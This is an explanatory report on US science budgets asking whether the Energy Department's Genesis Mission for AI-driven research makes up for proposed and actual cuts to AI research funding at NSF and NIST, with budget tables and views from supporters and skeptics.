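# Does the Energy Department's Genesis Mission make up for cuts to AI research at NSF and NIST?

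## What the Genesis Mission is, and what has been cut at NSF and NIST

The Genesis Mission is a US federal program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the national laboratories and their supercomputers, in charge. At the time, his administration was asking Congress to cut funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by more than 40 percent. For fiscal 2027, it has asked Congress to cut both by more than half.

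NSF funds basic research, mostly at universities. It was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science in fiscal 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing on the research budget. NIST is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. It works on ways to measure AI systems, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the most advanced models.

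Whether Genesis makes up for the cuts depends first on their size, which isn't obvious. Congress refused most of the cuts the president asked for in fiscal 2026, but NSF then held back a good part of the money Congress had provided.

### The executive order and the platform

Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gives the Secretary of Energy responsibility for building and running the program. The secretary may hand daily operations to a political appointee, and the job went to Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sets the general direction and brings in other agencies. He also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

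DOE must build the American Science and Security Platform, a single secure system that joins resources now scattered across laboratories and agencies. It includes the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, and scientific datasets that federal agencies have gathered over decades, along with private and synthetic data. DOE and its partners are to use these resources to train foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences, and to build AI agents that plan and carry out steps of research. The platform also includes robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI can direct. Together, the parts would form a loop in which, for example, a model trained on materials data proposes compounds, a simulation eliminates the poor candidates, a robotic laboratory makes and measures the rest, and the results are added to the data.

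The order gave DOE 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform, 90 days to find the computing resources, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 270 to try to show a working version on at least one challenge. In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges, and in March it set up the American Science Cloud, the platform's main computing infrastructure.

The mission's best-known aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The House Science Committee gives this as the goal, but it is not in the order's text. The order also specifies no funding amount, since only Congress can appropriate funds. It uses some form of the phrase "subject to available appropriations" seven times, and the only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which DOE must pay. Genesis had no defined budget at launch, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion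 to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Scientific American, 2026). The pledge in that headline came eight months after the launch.

Under the order, the science adviser is to help other agencies align their AI programs and data with the mission. NSF has promised to support it from its own budget, for instance by paying for very large datasets that AI systems can use. NSF is therefore contributing to Genesis, which might also have to make up for NSF's losses.

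### What counts as a cut

Federal money passes through three stages, and people speak of a "cut" when the figure drops at any of them. First, the president submits a budget request, which has no legal force. Next, House and Senate committees draft separate bills, and Congress passes appropriations laws, which set the enacted funding for a fiscal year that runs from October to September. If the two chambers have not agreed by 1 October, they usually pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily keeps agencies at roughly last year's level. Finally, the agency must commit, or "obligate", the money grant by grant before a university laboratory receives any.

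Congress also passes authorizations, which set out what it may later spend but provide no money. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, puts NSF's authorization for fiscal 2026 at $17.8 billion, about twice what the agency received. That large gap doesn't measure a cut, because an authorization isn't money the agency had.

### NSF's budget

For fiscal 2026 the president requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of 57%. Congress enacted $8.75 billion, as the Senate Commerce Committee reported in *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*, about 3% less than the $9.06 billion total for 2025. The 2025 total included $234 million in emergency construction money that the administration declined to spend, according to *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics. Without that money, the 2025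 total was $8.83 billion and the cut was less than 1%. Congress kept the main research account level at about $7.18 billion and cut science education and the agency's own operations.

In April 2026, the administration again proposed nearly the same budget for NSF, $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, which is 55% below the 2026 law. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) estimates that the agency would make 2,900 competitive awards, compared with 7,400 under its 2025 plan. It would fund 7% of research grant proposals, down from 18%, and the number of graduate students it supports would fall from 40,200 to 13,000.

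None of this is law. In May the House Appropriations Committee took up a bill that would give NSF $7 billion, a 20% cut (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science*, 2026). The Senate's draft, released in November, would give NSF $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) calls that a modest increase. The House figure is a weak guide to the outcome, because a House bill proposed the same amount for fiscal 2026 and the final law provided $1.75 billion more. A continuing resolution is in force until 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, wrote in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that funding levels were still unsettled.

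Across all its directorates, the divisions that cover groups of fields, NSF planned to spend $965.2 million on AI in 2025 and requests $655.2 million for 2027, a cut of $310 million, or 32%. There is no 2026 figure because NSF had not yet allocated that year's money when it wrote the request. AI would lose less than most fields, and its share of NSF's budget would rise from about 11% to about 17%. NSF calls AI a "Frontier Initiative", a label it reserves for areas of the highest strategic importance, and Zhang (2026) pointed out in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that even these areas would shrink.

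The directorate for computer and information science would fare much worse, with its budget falling 63%, from $932.7 million to $346.3 million. Much AI research sits in that directorate, so its budget overlaps with NSF's AI total and the two cannot be added together. Even if the directorate spent its whole budget on AI, about $309 million of the AI total, nearly half, would have to go through other parts of NSF. In 2025 the equivalent minimum was about $32 million. The request therefore implies a shift of AI money away from computer science, though NSF does not say how much of that money would pay for using AI in other fields.

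### NIST's budget

NIST looks at first like the same story. Congress enacted $1,847.1 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requests $853.9 million for 2027, a 54% cut. The 2026 figure, though, is swollen by local projects that members of Congress wrote into the law for one year only: $405.3 million in the research account and $257.9 million in construction, by the House Science Committee's count. Take those out and NIST had about $1,184 million in 2026, close to the $1,157 million of 2025. (The Senate Commerce Committee uses an earlier level of $1.46 billion, probably because the 2024 law also carried local projects.)

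The request is a cut of about 28% from the underlying $1,184 million. More than half of the cut would come from ending federal support for the $175 million Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. NIST's research account, again excluding the local projects, would fall by about 14%. The House bill nearly matches the president's request for NIST research, providing $725 million, which is $4 million less. The Senate draft has $1.1 billion for the agency as a whole.

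The administration wants to raise NIST's AI budget from $56 million to $73 million. Nearly all of the increase is for CAISI, whose budget would go from about $11 million to $27 million. The request would pay for 34 new AI positions. Quantum science and biotechnology, which share a budget program with AI at NIST, would lose $28 million and $19 million respectively. The administration is therefore proposing a large cut to AI research at NSF and an increase at NIST, while the rest of NIST would shrink. By these budget figures, the common claim that it is cutting AI research at both agencies is wrong about NIST.

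The figures below are in millions of dollars. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| | 2025 | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | 9,060 | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 | 8,800 |
| NSF, AI across all directorates | 965 | – | 655 | – | – |
| NSF, computer science directorate | 933 | – | 346 | – | – |
| NIST, total | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 | about 1,000 | 1,100 |
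| NIST, without one-time projects | – | 1,184 | 854 | – | – |
| NIST, AI | – | 56 | 73 | – | – |

### What NSF did with the money

The cuts in enacted funding alone would leave little for Genesis to make up. The main losses so far have come after the budget laws passed, through NSF's decisions about what funding to award and what to take back.

NSF began canceling grants in 2025. Federal records show that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, initiated terminations across the agency and that the White House also flagged awards to cut (FedScoop, *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*, 2026). The size of the loss is less certain. *Congress Approved $8.75 Billion for NSF. Then DOGE Terminated 1,752 Grants* (Griffin, 2026) values the 1,752 grants at $1.4 billion, but it is a company's blog post, and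 a grant's face value can include money already spent.

Then new awards slowed. At the July 2026 hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up. Scientific American reported that he was not aware of the details and answered that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. By the end of the fiscal year, NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). This is separate from the $1.4 billion in canceled grants, and the matching figures appear to be a coincidence.

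NSF has also made fewer grants in fiscal 2026, with 6,200 by mid-September, down from 8,600 by the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, took these numbers from Grant Witness, which tracks federal grants. Wen (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Nature*, put the expected total for the year at 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the lowest since the early 1980s.

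Part of that drop comes from a change in how NSF pays for grants. NSF used to pay many grants in yearly installments, but staff say they are no longer allowed to do so in most cases. A five-year grant worth $200,000 a year used to take $200,000 from the first year's budget. Paid up front, it takes $1 million, which would otherwise have covered the first year of five such grants. NSF has also been paying off the remaining installments on older grants in lump sums. These changes would have reduced the number of new awards even if NSF had spent its whole budget. But it did not, and its obligations stood at $6.3 billion in mid-September, compared with $8.1 billion the year before. A change in the timing of payments cannot explain that fall in total spending.

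The effect on AI research is difficult to establish. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that astronomy grants fell by half, materials research grants by more than 40%, and physics grants by only 13%, but its breakdown covers the physical sciences and not computer science. Wen reports that new awards fell in every part of NSF, which must include computer science, but the declines in the physical sciences vary so much that the average is a poor guess for any one field. There are also signs that AI had some protection. The directorate for social and behavioral science, which the administration wants to close, made only 84 new awards by August, about a ninth of its usual number, and AI was one of the few subjects they covered.

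Some of the withheld money may yet reach AI researchers. NSF put about $1 billion into a central account, and an unnamed employee told *Nature* that most of it was for a program of major research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. Other insiders point to X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion initiative for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF cut hundreds of its traditional programs by 20% to 30% or more, and that sources suspect it did so to pay for X-Labs. Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. In a social media post quoted in Eos's *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*, Daniel Feshbach wrote that the agency appears to be defying that directive.

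NSF has responded publicly that it is investing in fundamental research and prefers longer and larger awards. It has also announced 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research. A call only invites applications, but NSF has time to make the awards, because its research money stays available for two years and it did not have to return unspent 2026 funds to the Treasury in September. NSF can therefore still award the $1.4 billion, though late and perhaps to different people.

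Staff losses are harder to quantify. The administration reduced NSF's workforce, which Wen lists as one cause of the agency's trouble issuing grants. Congress cut the account that pays for NSF's staff and operations from $448 million to $355 million in 2026, the amount the president had requested. In April 2026 Trump also dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board, which governs NSF. NIST's budget papers show planned changes to positions rather than actual departures. They would add the 34 AI posts and cut 89 posts along with the manufacturing program. DOE, which leads Genesis, is also down more than 1,000 scientists and technical staff, according to a New York Times investigation that Nidever (2026) reposted as *How Trump Is Dismantling America's Scientific Research Machine*.

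### Three tests of an offset

Genesis makes up for the cuts at NSF and NIST only if it matches what was lost in the amount of funding, the kind of work supported and the people funded.

To make up for the cuts in amount, Genesis would have to bring enough money that the government was not already spending on research. For scale, the administration wants to cut NSF's yearly AI spending by $310 million, and NSF held back $1.4 billion across all fields in 2026.

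"AI research" covers two activities, and funding for one may do little for the other. AI for science uses AI to make discoveries in other fields, such as materials science or fusion. Foundational AI research studies the methods, limits, reliability and theory of AI itself.

Even if the Genesis Mission funded the same kind and amount of research that was cut, the money could go to different people. NSF supports professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at universities across the country, and a program that runs through national laboratories and their industrial partners might not reach them.

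## What supporters and skeptics say

The officials in charge of Genesis argue that the government has been spending its research money badly and that AI can produce more science per dollar. They do not present the program as compensation for cuts at NSF and NIST. Some skeptics like the program but object to shrinking NSF at the same time, and others expect the cuts to deprive Genesis of the scientists and data it needs.

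### More science per dollar

The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of all of "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", Gil said at an event covered in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. The president's 2027 request would cut NSF by about $4.8 billion a year, or half a percent of a trillion dollars, so even a slight gain across all American research could be worth more than the loss. But companies account for about $700 billion of the spending, as Kratsios (2026) notes in *Science: A New Golden Age*, and they have historically put most of it into late-stage product development, so speeding up that work wouldn't replace a canceled grant in mathematics.

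Much of the gain would have to come from sharing. A research group that cleans up a dataset or trains a model usually does so for itself, but on a common platform thousands of other scientists could use the result at little extra cost. Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that DOE would have to prepare data for AI "discipline by discipline and field by field" (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Robotic laboratories would speed up experiments. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the launch well-timed and cites a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student runs in four years. Discoveries may not rise as fast as the number of experiments.

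Supporters also want agencies to stop duplicating each other's work. At the December hearing, Gil assured Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, that DOE would not duplicate work at NSF, NIST or the Defense Department. He said other agencies had come to DOE with the same concern and told it, "Let's leverage what you're building." This is the closest supporters come to arguing that Genesis offsets a cut. A university group that can use DOE's supercomputers and models needs less NSF money for computing, but it still needs money for salaries and student support.

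Gil cites China as the reason for urgency. He told the committee that an adversary that changed its methods sooner would end up "1,000x better" rather than 10% better, basing this on AI models that work 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. But research also takes experiments, equipment and people, which rarely speed up by nearly that much, and Kratsios himself expects outdated institutions to slow down even the best models. More modestly, Gil argues that the United States can't set its own timetable. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes him as saying in April, "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time."

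Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the first research teams in July. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, Dahlkamp (2026) reported in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the department promises faster breakthroughs in energy, basic science and national security, and emphasizes that the response spanned all 50 states.

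### The argument for funding different people

*Science: A New Golden Age*, which Kratsios sent to the president on 21 July 2026, argues more broadly for changing whom the government funds. Kratsios presents it as a successor to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by Vannevar Bush that led to the creation of NSF. Bush expected universities to do basic research with federal money and industry to turn the results into products. Kratsios argues that basic and applied research now advance each other, and that much of the best equipment and engineering talent is outside universities.

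He complains that research spending has grown while scientific productivity has slowed. He writes that researchers spend nearly half their working hours on administration and that some grants take almost two years from application to award. Review panels choose by consensus, which discourages unusual ideas.

Kratsios wants the government to put "the individual scientist over legacy institutions". It would offer more fellowships that graduate students can take from one university to another, and longer grants for outstanding researchers. A reviewer could use a "golden ticket" to back a proposal that the rest of the panel disliked. More money would go to new kinds of organization, including NSF's X-Labs, and less to universities' overhead costs. Kratsios also asks the government to "fully fund and expand" Genesis. Agencies had to submit plans for carrying out these recommendations within 90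 days and must follow an accompanying memo in their fiscal 2028 budget proposals, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026).

Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, considers the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak. The administration's other policies also fit poorly with the remedies Kratsios proposes. He recommends expanding NSF's graduate fellowships, but under the president's 2027 request NSF would support far fewer graduate students. The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. Scientific American reported that thousands of scientists have criticized the rule. Kratsios defended it as a response to a decline in groundbreaking proposals and said NSF's awards would still depend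 on merit.

None of these officials says that Genesis replaces the work of NSF or NIST. In his July 2026 testimony to the House Science Committee, Kratsios calls it the "central hub" for AI in federal science, which both agencies are joining. His report describes universities as essential for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, Gil said he wants Congress to appropriate more for research in general. The officials instead claim that Genesis should set priorities. But Kratsios also told the committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, and when the budget shrinks, priorities determine what loses money.

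Kratsios testified that work on the Genesis challenges will "inspire and test new AI methods and architectures" and so improve AI itself. If he is right, Genesis would produce some of the foundational AI research that NSF has traditionally funded, as a by-product of solving problems in other sciences.

### Worth having, but no substitute

Asad Ramzanali, who was OSTP's chief of staff under President Joe Biden, told Liu that the $293 million competition for Genesis research teams was "a good thing to do", but he objected that it came alongside the proposed cut to NSF. He thinks DOE and NSF have different roles. NSF spent decades funding research that led to today's AI, and the next advances may come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists as well as from AI researchers. That is a reason to keep funding research that has no known use yet, which a list of challenges tends to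 leave out. "We actually have to do all of the above," he said.

NSF also describes its work as complementary to DOE's. A representative told Liu that the country needs both Genesis and the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led program that gives researchers access to computing and data. NSF's leaders answer to the president, so they could hardly have called Genesis a threat. Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, also announced a letter encouraging researchers to align their proposals with the goals of Genesis, with a focus on AI for science (*Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*). If more researchers do so, NSF's research will differ less from what Genesis already supports.

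Navin Girishankar of CSIS told Axios that the administration's scientific ambitions are hard to reconcile with four decades of decline in public research spending. The decline he describes began long before the current cuts. Kratsios writes that government funding has grown. Both can be right if spending has risen in dollars but fallen as a share of the economy.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would give Genesis more money, but only after DOE narrows it. The executive order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, but Genesis has 26 challenges, including producing fusion power, constructing buildings and digitizing old nuclear records. DOE's call for proposals then listed 21 priority areas that only partly match the 26. DOE is also building a platform for scientists in general, which IFP considers a different job. A project to speed up nuclear cleanup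 can rely on one laboratory's data and specialists and another's supercomputer, while a general platform for materials science has to connect data, robots and computers across many laboratories.

IFP wants DOE to decide whether the platform or the challenges come first, and to choose a handful of numerical goals. One existing challenge aims to deliver nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. With goals like that and a clear spending plan, IFP argues, DOE would deserve a larger budget. IFP admits that its advice is politically awkward, because dropping challenges would favor some national laboratories over others and could weaken support for Genesis among the members of Congress who represent them.

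IFP also warns DOE against relying entirely on Genesis, because some fields lack the data or instruments that AI needs. It adds that small, early DOE investments contributed to successes such as CRISPR gene editing and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. IFP makes this point about DOE's own research, but it applies at least as well to NSF, which mainly funds basic research.

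### The cuts as a threat to Genesis

Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, told the December 2025 hearing that she was enthusiastic about Genesis but worried about what the administration was doing to DOE. It had proposed cutting the 2026 budget of DOE's Office of Science, which funds most of the national laboratories and basic research in the physical sciences, by 7%. She said it had also terminated billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists".

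Ashley Belanger of Ars Technica reported a broader version of this argument the same month, in an article that JL (2025) reposted as *US AI Ambitions Degraded If DOGE Science, Tech Cuts Allowed To Stand*. Arati Prabhakar, who directed OSTP under Biden, told her that the executive order was "a Band-Aid on a giant gash" and that Genesis would fail unless the government repaired the damage to research agencies and universities.

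Much of the concern is about skilled workers. Kathryn Kelley directs the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents more than 100 universities and computing centers. She called Genesis a possible "step in the right direction", but said it needs the kind of skilled staff and stable programs that the cuts had disrupted at NSF and elsewhere. Chris Glass, who studies student mobility at Boston College, asked where the talent would come from. Most foreign students who earn U.S. doctorates in science and engineering stay in the country, but the administration had recently imposed a $100,000 payment for some skilled-worker visas.

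Gil's own plans make this concern credible. He wants to train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and many of them would have to come through graduate programs that NSF helps fund. But a doctorate takes about five years or more, so a smaller intake in 2026 might not leave the laboratories short of staff until the 2030s. Early reports from universities are hard to interpret. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that a lack of funding had led the computer science department to recruit no more than three graduate researchers, but that limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

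The argument about data is weaker. Prabhakar said that datasets useful for health and disaster prevention were eroding or disappearing. Those losses matter, but Genesis began with energy, physics and materials, fields in which DOE's laboratories have their own large datasets. Kelley said that advanced nuclear research, one of the program's priorities, is short of data, but she described this as a gap in what scientists have collected and did not blame the cuts.

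Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that the administration had weakened the policies that protect agency science from political interference. As a result, scientists might doubt the data on the platform, or the public might doubt the results. Paul Josephson, a historian of science at Colby College, argued that nobody can schedule discoveries and called Genesis "a hope without funding". He was right that the executive order provided no funding. He also doubted that Genesis would advance much before the midterm elections, but by then DOE had unveiled the platform and chosen its first research teams.

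Representative Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who expects to chair the House Science Committee from January, accuses agencies of withholding money that Congress told them to spend "so that they can move it around for their own pet projects". *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (Alder, 2026) reports that she and Ross want laws that leave agencies less discretion. Lofgren did not name Genesis in that complaint, and her legislative priorities are AI, fusion and quantum technology, all of which Genesis covers. She objects to how the administration moves money, and she may well support AI for science.

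### How supporters answer

Supporters can point out that the federal government is spending about $200 billion on research this year, roughly as much as under earlier administrations, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Is Dismantling the U.S. Scientific Research Machine* (2026). However, the Times article argues that a steady total can hide large losses at one agency. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has also rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

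Gil responds that Genesis will help train people. He told the December hearing that universities would be "a pillar" of the mission, and that the country needs more students who know both computing and a physical science and who spend time in the national laboratories. He also cites the program's 5,000 proposals, a DOE record and about two and a half times as many as its next-largest competition received. Plenty of scientists want to take part, but some may have applied because they needed money after NSF slowed its grants.

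Gil agrees with the skeptics on one point, saying in November, "We are limited by funding" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

Supporters and skeptics disagree about whether the Genesis money is new and sufficient, and whether it pays for the same work as the AI research cut at NSF and NIST. Budget records can help answer these factual questions, but they can't settle whether American science has slowed down or whether a government can plan discoveries.

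## Is the Genesis money new, and is it enough?

Little of the money behind Genesis is new. DOE has paid for most Genesis awards from its regular budget, and other agencies are to supply much of the rest from theirs. The clearest addition is $150 million that Congress gave DOE for civilian AI research in 2025, before Genesis existed. That one-time sum is about half of the $310 million a year that the administration wants to cut from NSF's AI spending.

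### Where DOE's money comes from

The $150 million comes from the 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the law also gave $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Both sums came on top of DOE's annual budget, so they count as new. But Congress had already set aside the $150 million for AI for science, and DOE would presumably have spent it that way without an executive order.

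In December 2025 DOE announced its first Genesis awards, worth $320 million. Zhang reported that most of the projects were at national laboratories. Argonne, near Chicago, received $30 million. In March 2026 DOE opened the competition for research teams, with about $294 million. IFP found that most of the money for both rounds came from DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, or from funds the laboratories set aside for research they choose themselves. Some came from the 2025 law, so adding the law's $265 million to the two rounds would count some of that money twice.

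The Department of Energy's guidance for applicants, *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), confirms this for the second round, describing the $293.76 million as "prior and current fiscal year funds". The competition also depended on what individual DOE offices could afford. In April DOE removed two offices from several topics because those offices had put no money into the competition, which eliminated one research area. It also closed 12 other areas to large projects for the year.

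In October DOE announced $159 million for 12 larger projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) does not specify whether this is part of the $294 million, but the award sizes suggest that the first year of this funding is. The competition offered Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for small teams over nine months, and Phase II awards of roughly $6 million to $15 million for large teams over three years. The October awards average about $13 million, which fits Phase II.

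The totals fit too, if DOE pays for the large projects one year at a time. It chose 278 projects in July and added six small ones in October. The largest of the July projects was a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. If the other 283 were all Phase I awards, they would cost between $142 million and $212 million. Adding the full $60 million and $159 million for the large projects would bring the total to at least $360 million, well over what DOE had. Adding only their first year, about $73 million, would bring it to between $215 million and $285 million.

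On that reading, the remaining $146 million for the large projects depends on future appropriations from Congress. The small projects are even less secure, because DOE will review each one after about six months, expects to promote "only a small fraction" to Phase II, and will end the rest.

| Genesis funding | Amount | Period | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 law, civilian AI for science | $150 million | One time | Yes, but it predates Genesis |
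| 2025 law, NNSA | $115 million | One time | Yes, for the nuclear weapons agency |
| Awards of December 2025 | $320 million | Varies by project | Mostly not |
| Competition of March 2026 | $294 million | 2026 and earlier budgets | Mostly not |
| Larger projects of October 2026 | $159 million | Probably three years | No, and it overlaps with the row above |
| Industry commitments | $2.5 billion | Not stated | Yes, but mostly computing and model access |
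| Pledges by more than 15 agencies | Over $5 billion | Not stated | Partly existing agency budgets |

Industry's contribution is the largest new item. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, its group of outside partners, and by November Wilkinson put the industry total at $2.5 billion. It is mostly computing time, access to AI models, and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. The July commitments also included some direct funding, but DOE gave no separate figure for it.

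These gifts are hard to compare with a federal grant because a company can value a computing credit at its list price even if providing it costs much less. In return, companies in the consortium benefit from DOE's data, expertise and infrastructure.

### The $5 billion pledge

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced more than $5 billion for Genesis, the largest figure attached to it so far. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the money as "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, in the form of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. It gives no breakdown by agency and no time period. If the money is for one year, it exceeds the entire cut the president wants at NSF, but over five years it would be about $1 billion a year.

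The agencies' announcements account for about two-fifths of it. Skinner (2026) collected them for SSTI, an organization that follows state and federal science policy. The Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. NSF listed $400 million over four years for a network of automated laboratories, $83 million for data centers and planning grants, and $100 million for a competition to build AI datasets. Together these come to about $2.1 billion. Well over half of that is Defense money for fiscal 2027, and Congress has not finished that year's budget.

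Skinner also writes that DOE's 278 July projects will share up to $5 billion, but that figure must be the government-wide pledge. Even if each project received $15 million, the top of the usual range for large teams, the total would be $4.2 billion, and DOE expected most of the projects to be small.

Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, Scientific American reported. He also expects total research funding to fall in 2027, so the pledge is mainly a decision about how to use agency budgets. Some of what it covers, such as datasets and facilities, already exists, and opening these to more researchers could help science a good deal without new money.

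The letter that Stone announced, NSF's *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*, invites researchers to apply to programs that are already open and to begin their proposal titles with "Genesis Mission:". It offers no separate budget. A proposal can qualify without using AI, as long as it is early-stage research that would advance one of the Genesis challenges.

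The automated laboratories have a similar history. NSF first presented the network as a successor to its own past investments, such as NSFNET, a forerunner of the modern internet. When it chose the 20 teams, NSF called the awards a "core NSF contribution" to Genesis. NSF is investing $380 million, or about $95 million a year. The only money from outside its budget is about $20 million from the Astera Institute, a private funder.

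Money that NSF relabels in this way cannot make up for a cut to NSF, because it is already part of NSF's budget. Suppose Congress cut NSF's AI spending from $965 million to $655 million, as the president has asked, and NSF then counted every remaining dollar toward Genesis. The government could announce that NSF was contributing $655 million to the mission, but researchers would still have $310 million less than before.

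The Defense money, by contrast, does not come out of NSF's budget. If Congress added $1.3 billion to defense research for Genesis, total federal spending on AI for science would rise. But the Defense Department has described the sum as its contribution to Genesis, which doesn't show that it is an increase. Funding for one of its main projects, a computing system for biosecurity built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is to grow from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027.

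### Is DOE taking money from its other research?

Genesis could also reduce total science funding by taking money from other work at DOE. Physicists began to worry about this almost as soon as it started. In November 2025 DOE announced new offices, including one for AI and quantum technology, and Adrian Cho reported in *Science* that the department might form them from pieces of the Office of Science. "We can't abandon the rest of science," an anonymous observer of the department told him.

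By March 2026 the Office of Science was reorganizing its physics programs. Every physicist who spoke to ScienceInsider, the news service of *Science*, expected their program to lose money to Genesis. Nuclear physicists were especially uneasy because theirs is one of the smaller programs. These were only expectations, and people whose program is being reorganized have reason to fear the worst.

Gil denied any diversion in his November interview with Zhang, and DOE has kept its ordinary grants going. In September it opened its annual competition for basic research in fields such as nuclear physics and fusion, with up to $400 million available, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026). That figure is a maximum, and the announcement doesn't show how much each field will receive. Still, if DOE were stripping its core programs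 to pay for Genesis, it would be unlikely to offer more for basic research than it had offered Genesis teams in the spring.

The budget figures suggest that Genesis took some money from other DOE work, though perhaps not much. Even if all $265 million from the 2025 law went into the two rounds of Genesis awards, about $350 million of their $614 million had to come from elsewhere in DOE. The Office of Science's budget grew by only about $200 million over the same period. Cho gives it as $8.2 billion in late 2025, and the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories that work with the office, implies $8.4 billion for 2026. If the whole increase had gone to Genesis, DOE would still have needed about $150 million from existing budgets.

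That doesn't prove any physicist lost a grant. Other DOE offices contributed too, some of the money was left over from earlier years, and some of the Genesis projects continue AI work that the Office of Science already supported. Gil might reasonably say that paying for AI in fusion research out of the fusion budget diverts nothing. A fusion scientist who doesn't use AI would see it differently, because less money would be left to compete for. In both views, moving money from one DOE project to another doesn't increase total funding for American research, so it can't make up for a loss at NSF.

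The president's 2027 request would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or about 13%, while providing $1.2 billion for the new Office of AI and Quantum. The deepest cut would be to biological and environmental research, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). DOE would end its research on atmospheric systems, close a facility that measures atmospheric radiation, and cut its modeling of the Earth and environment by 76%. The remaining modeling would focus on AI and Genesis.

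On paper, DOE's science budget would rise by about $100 million overall. The gain could be smaller or disappear if the new office also took over work that the Office of Science funds today, because part of the $1.2 billion would then replace existing funding.

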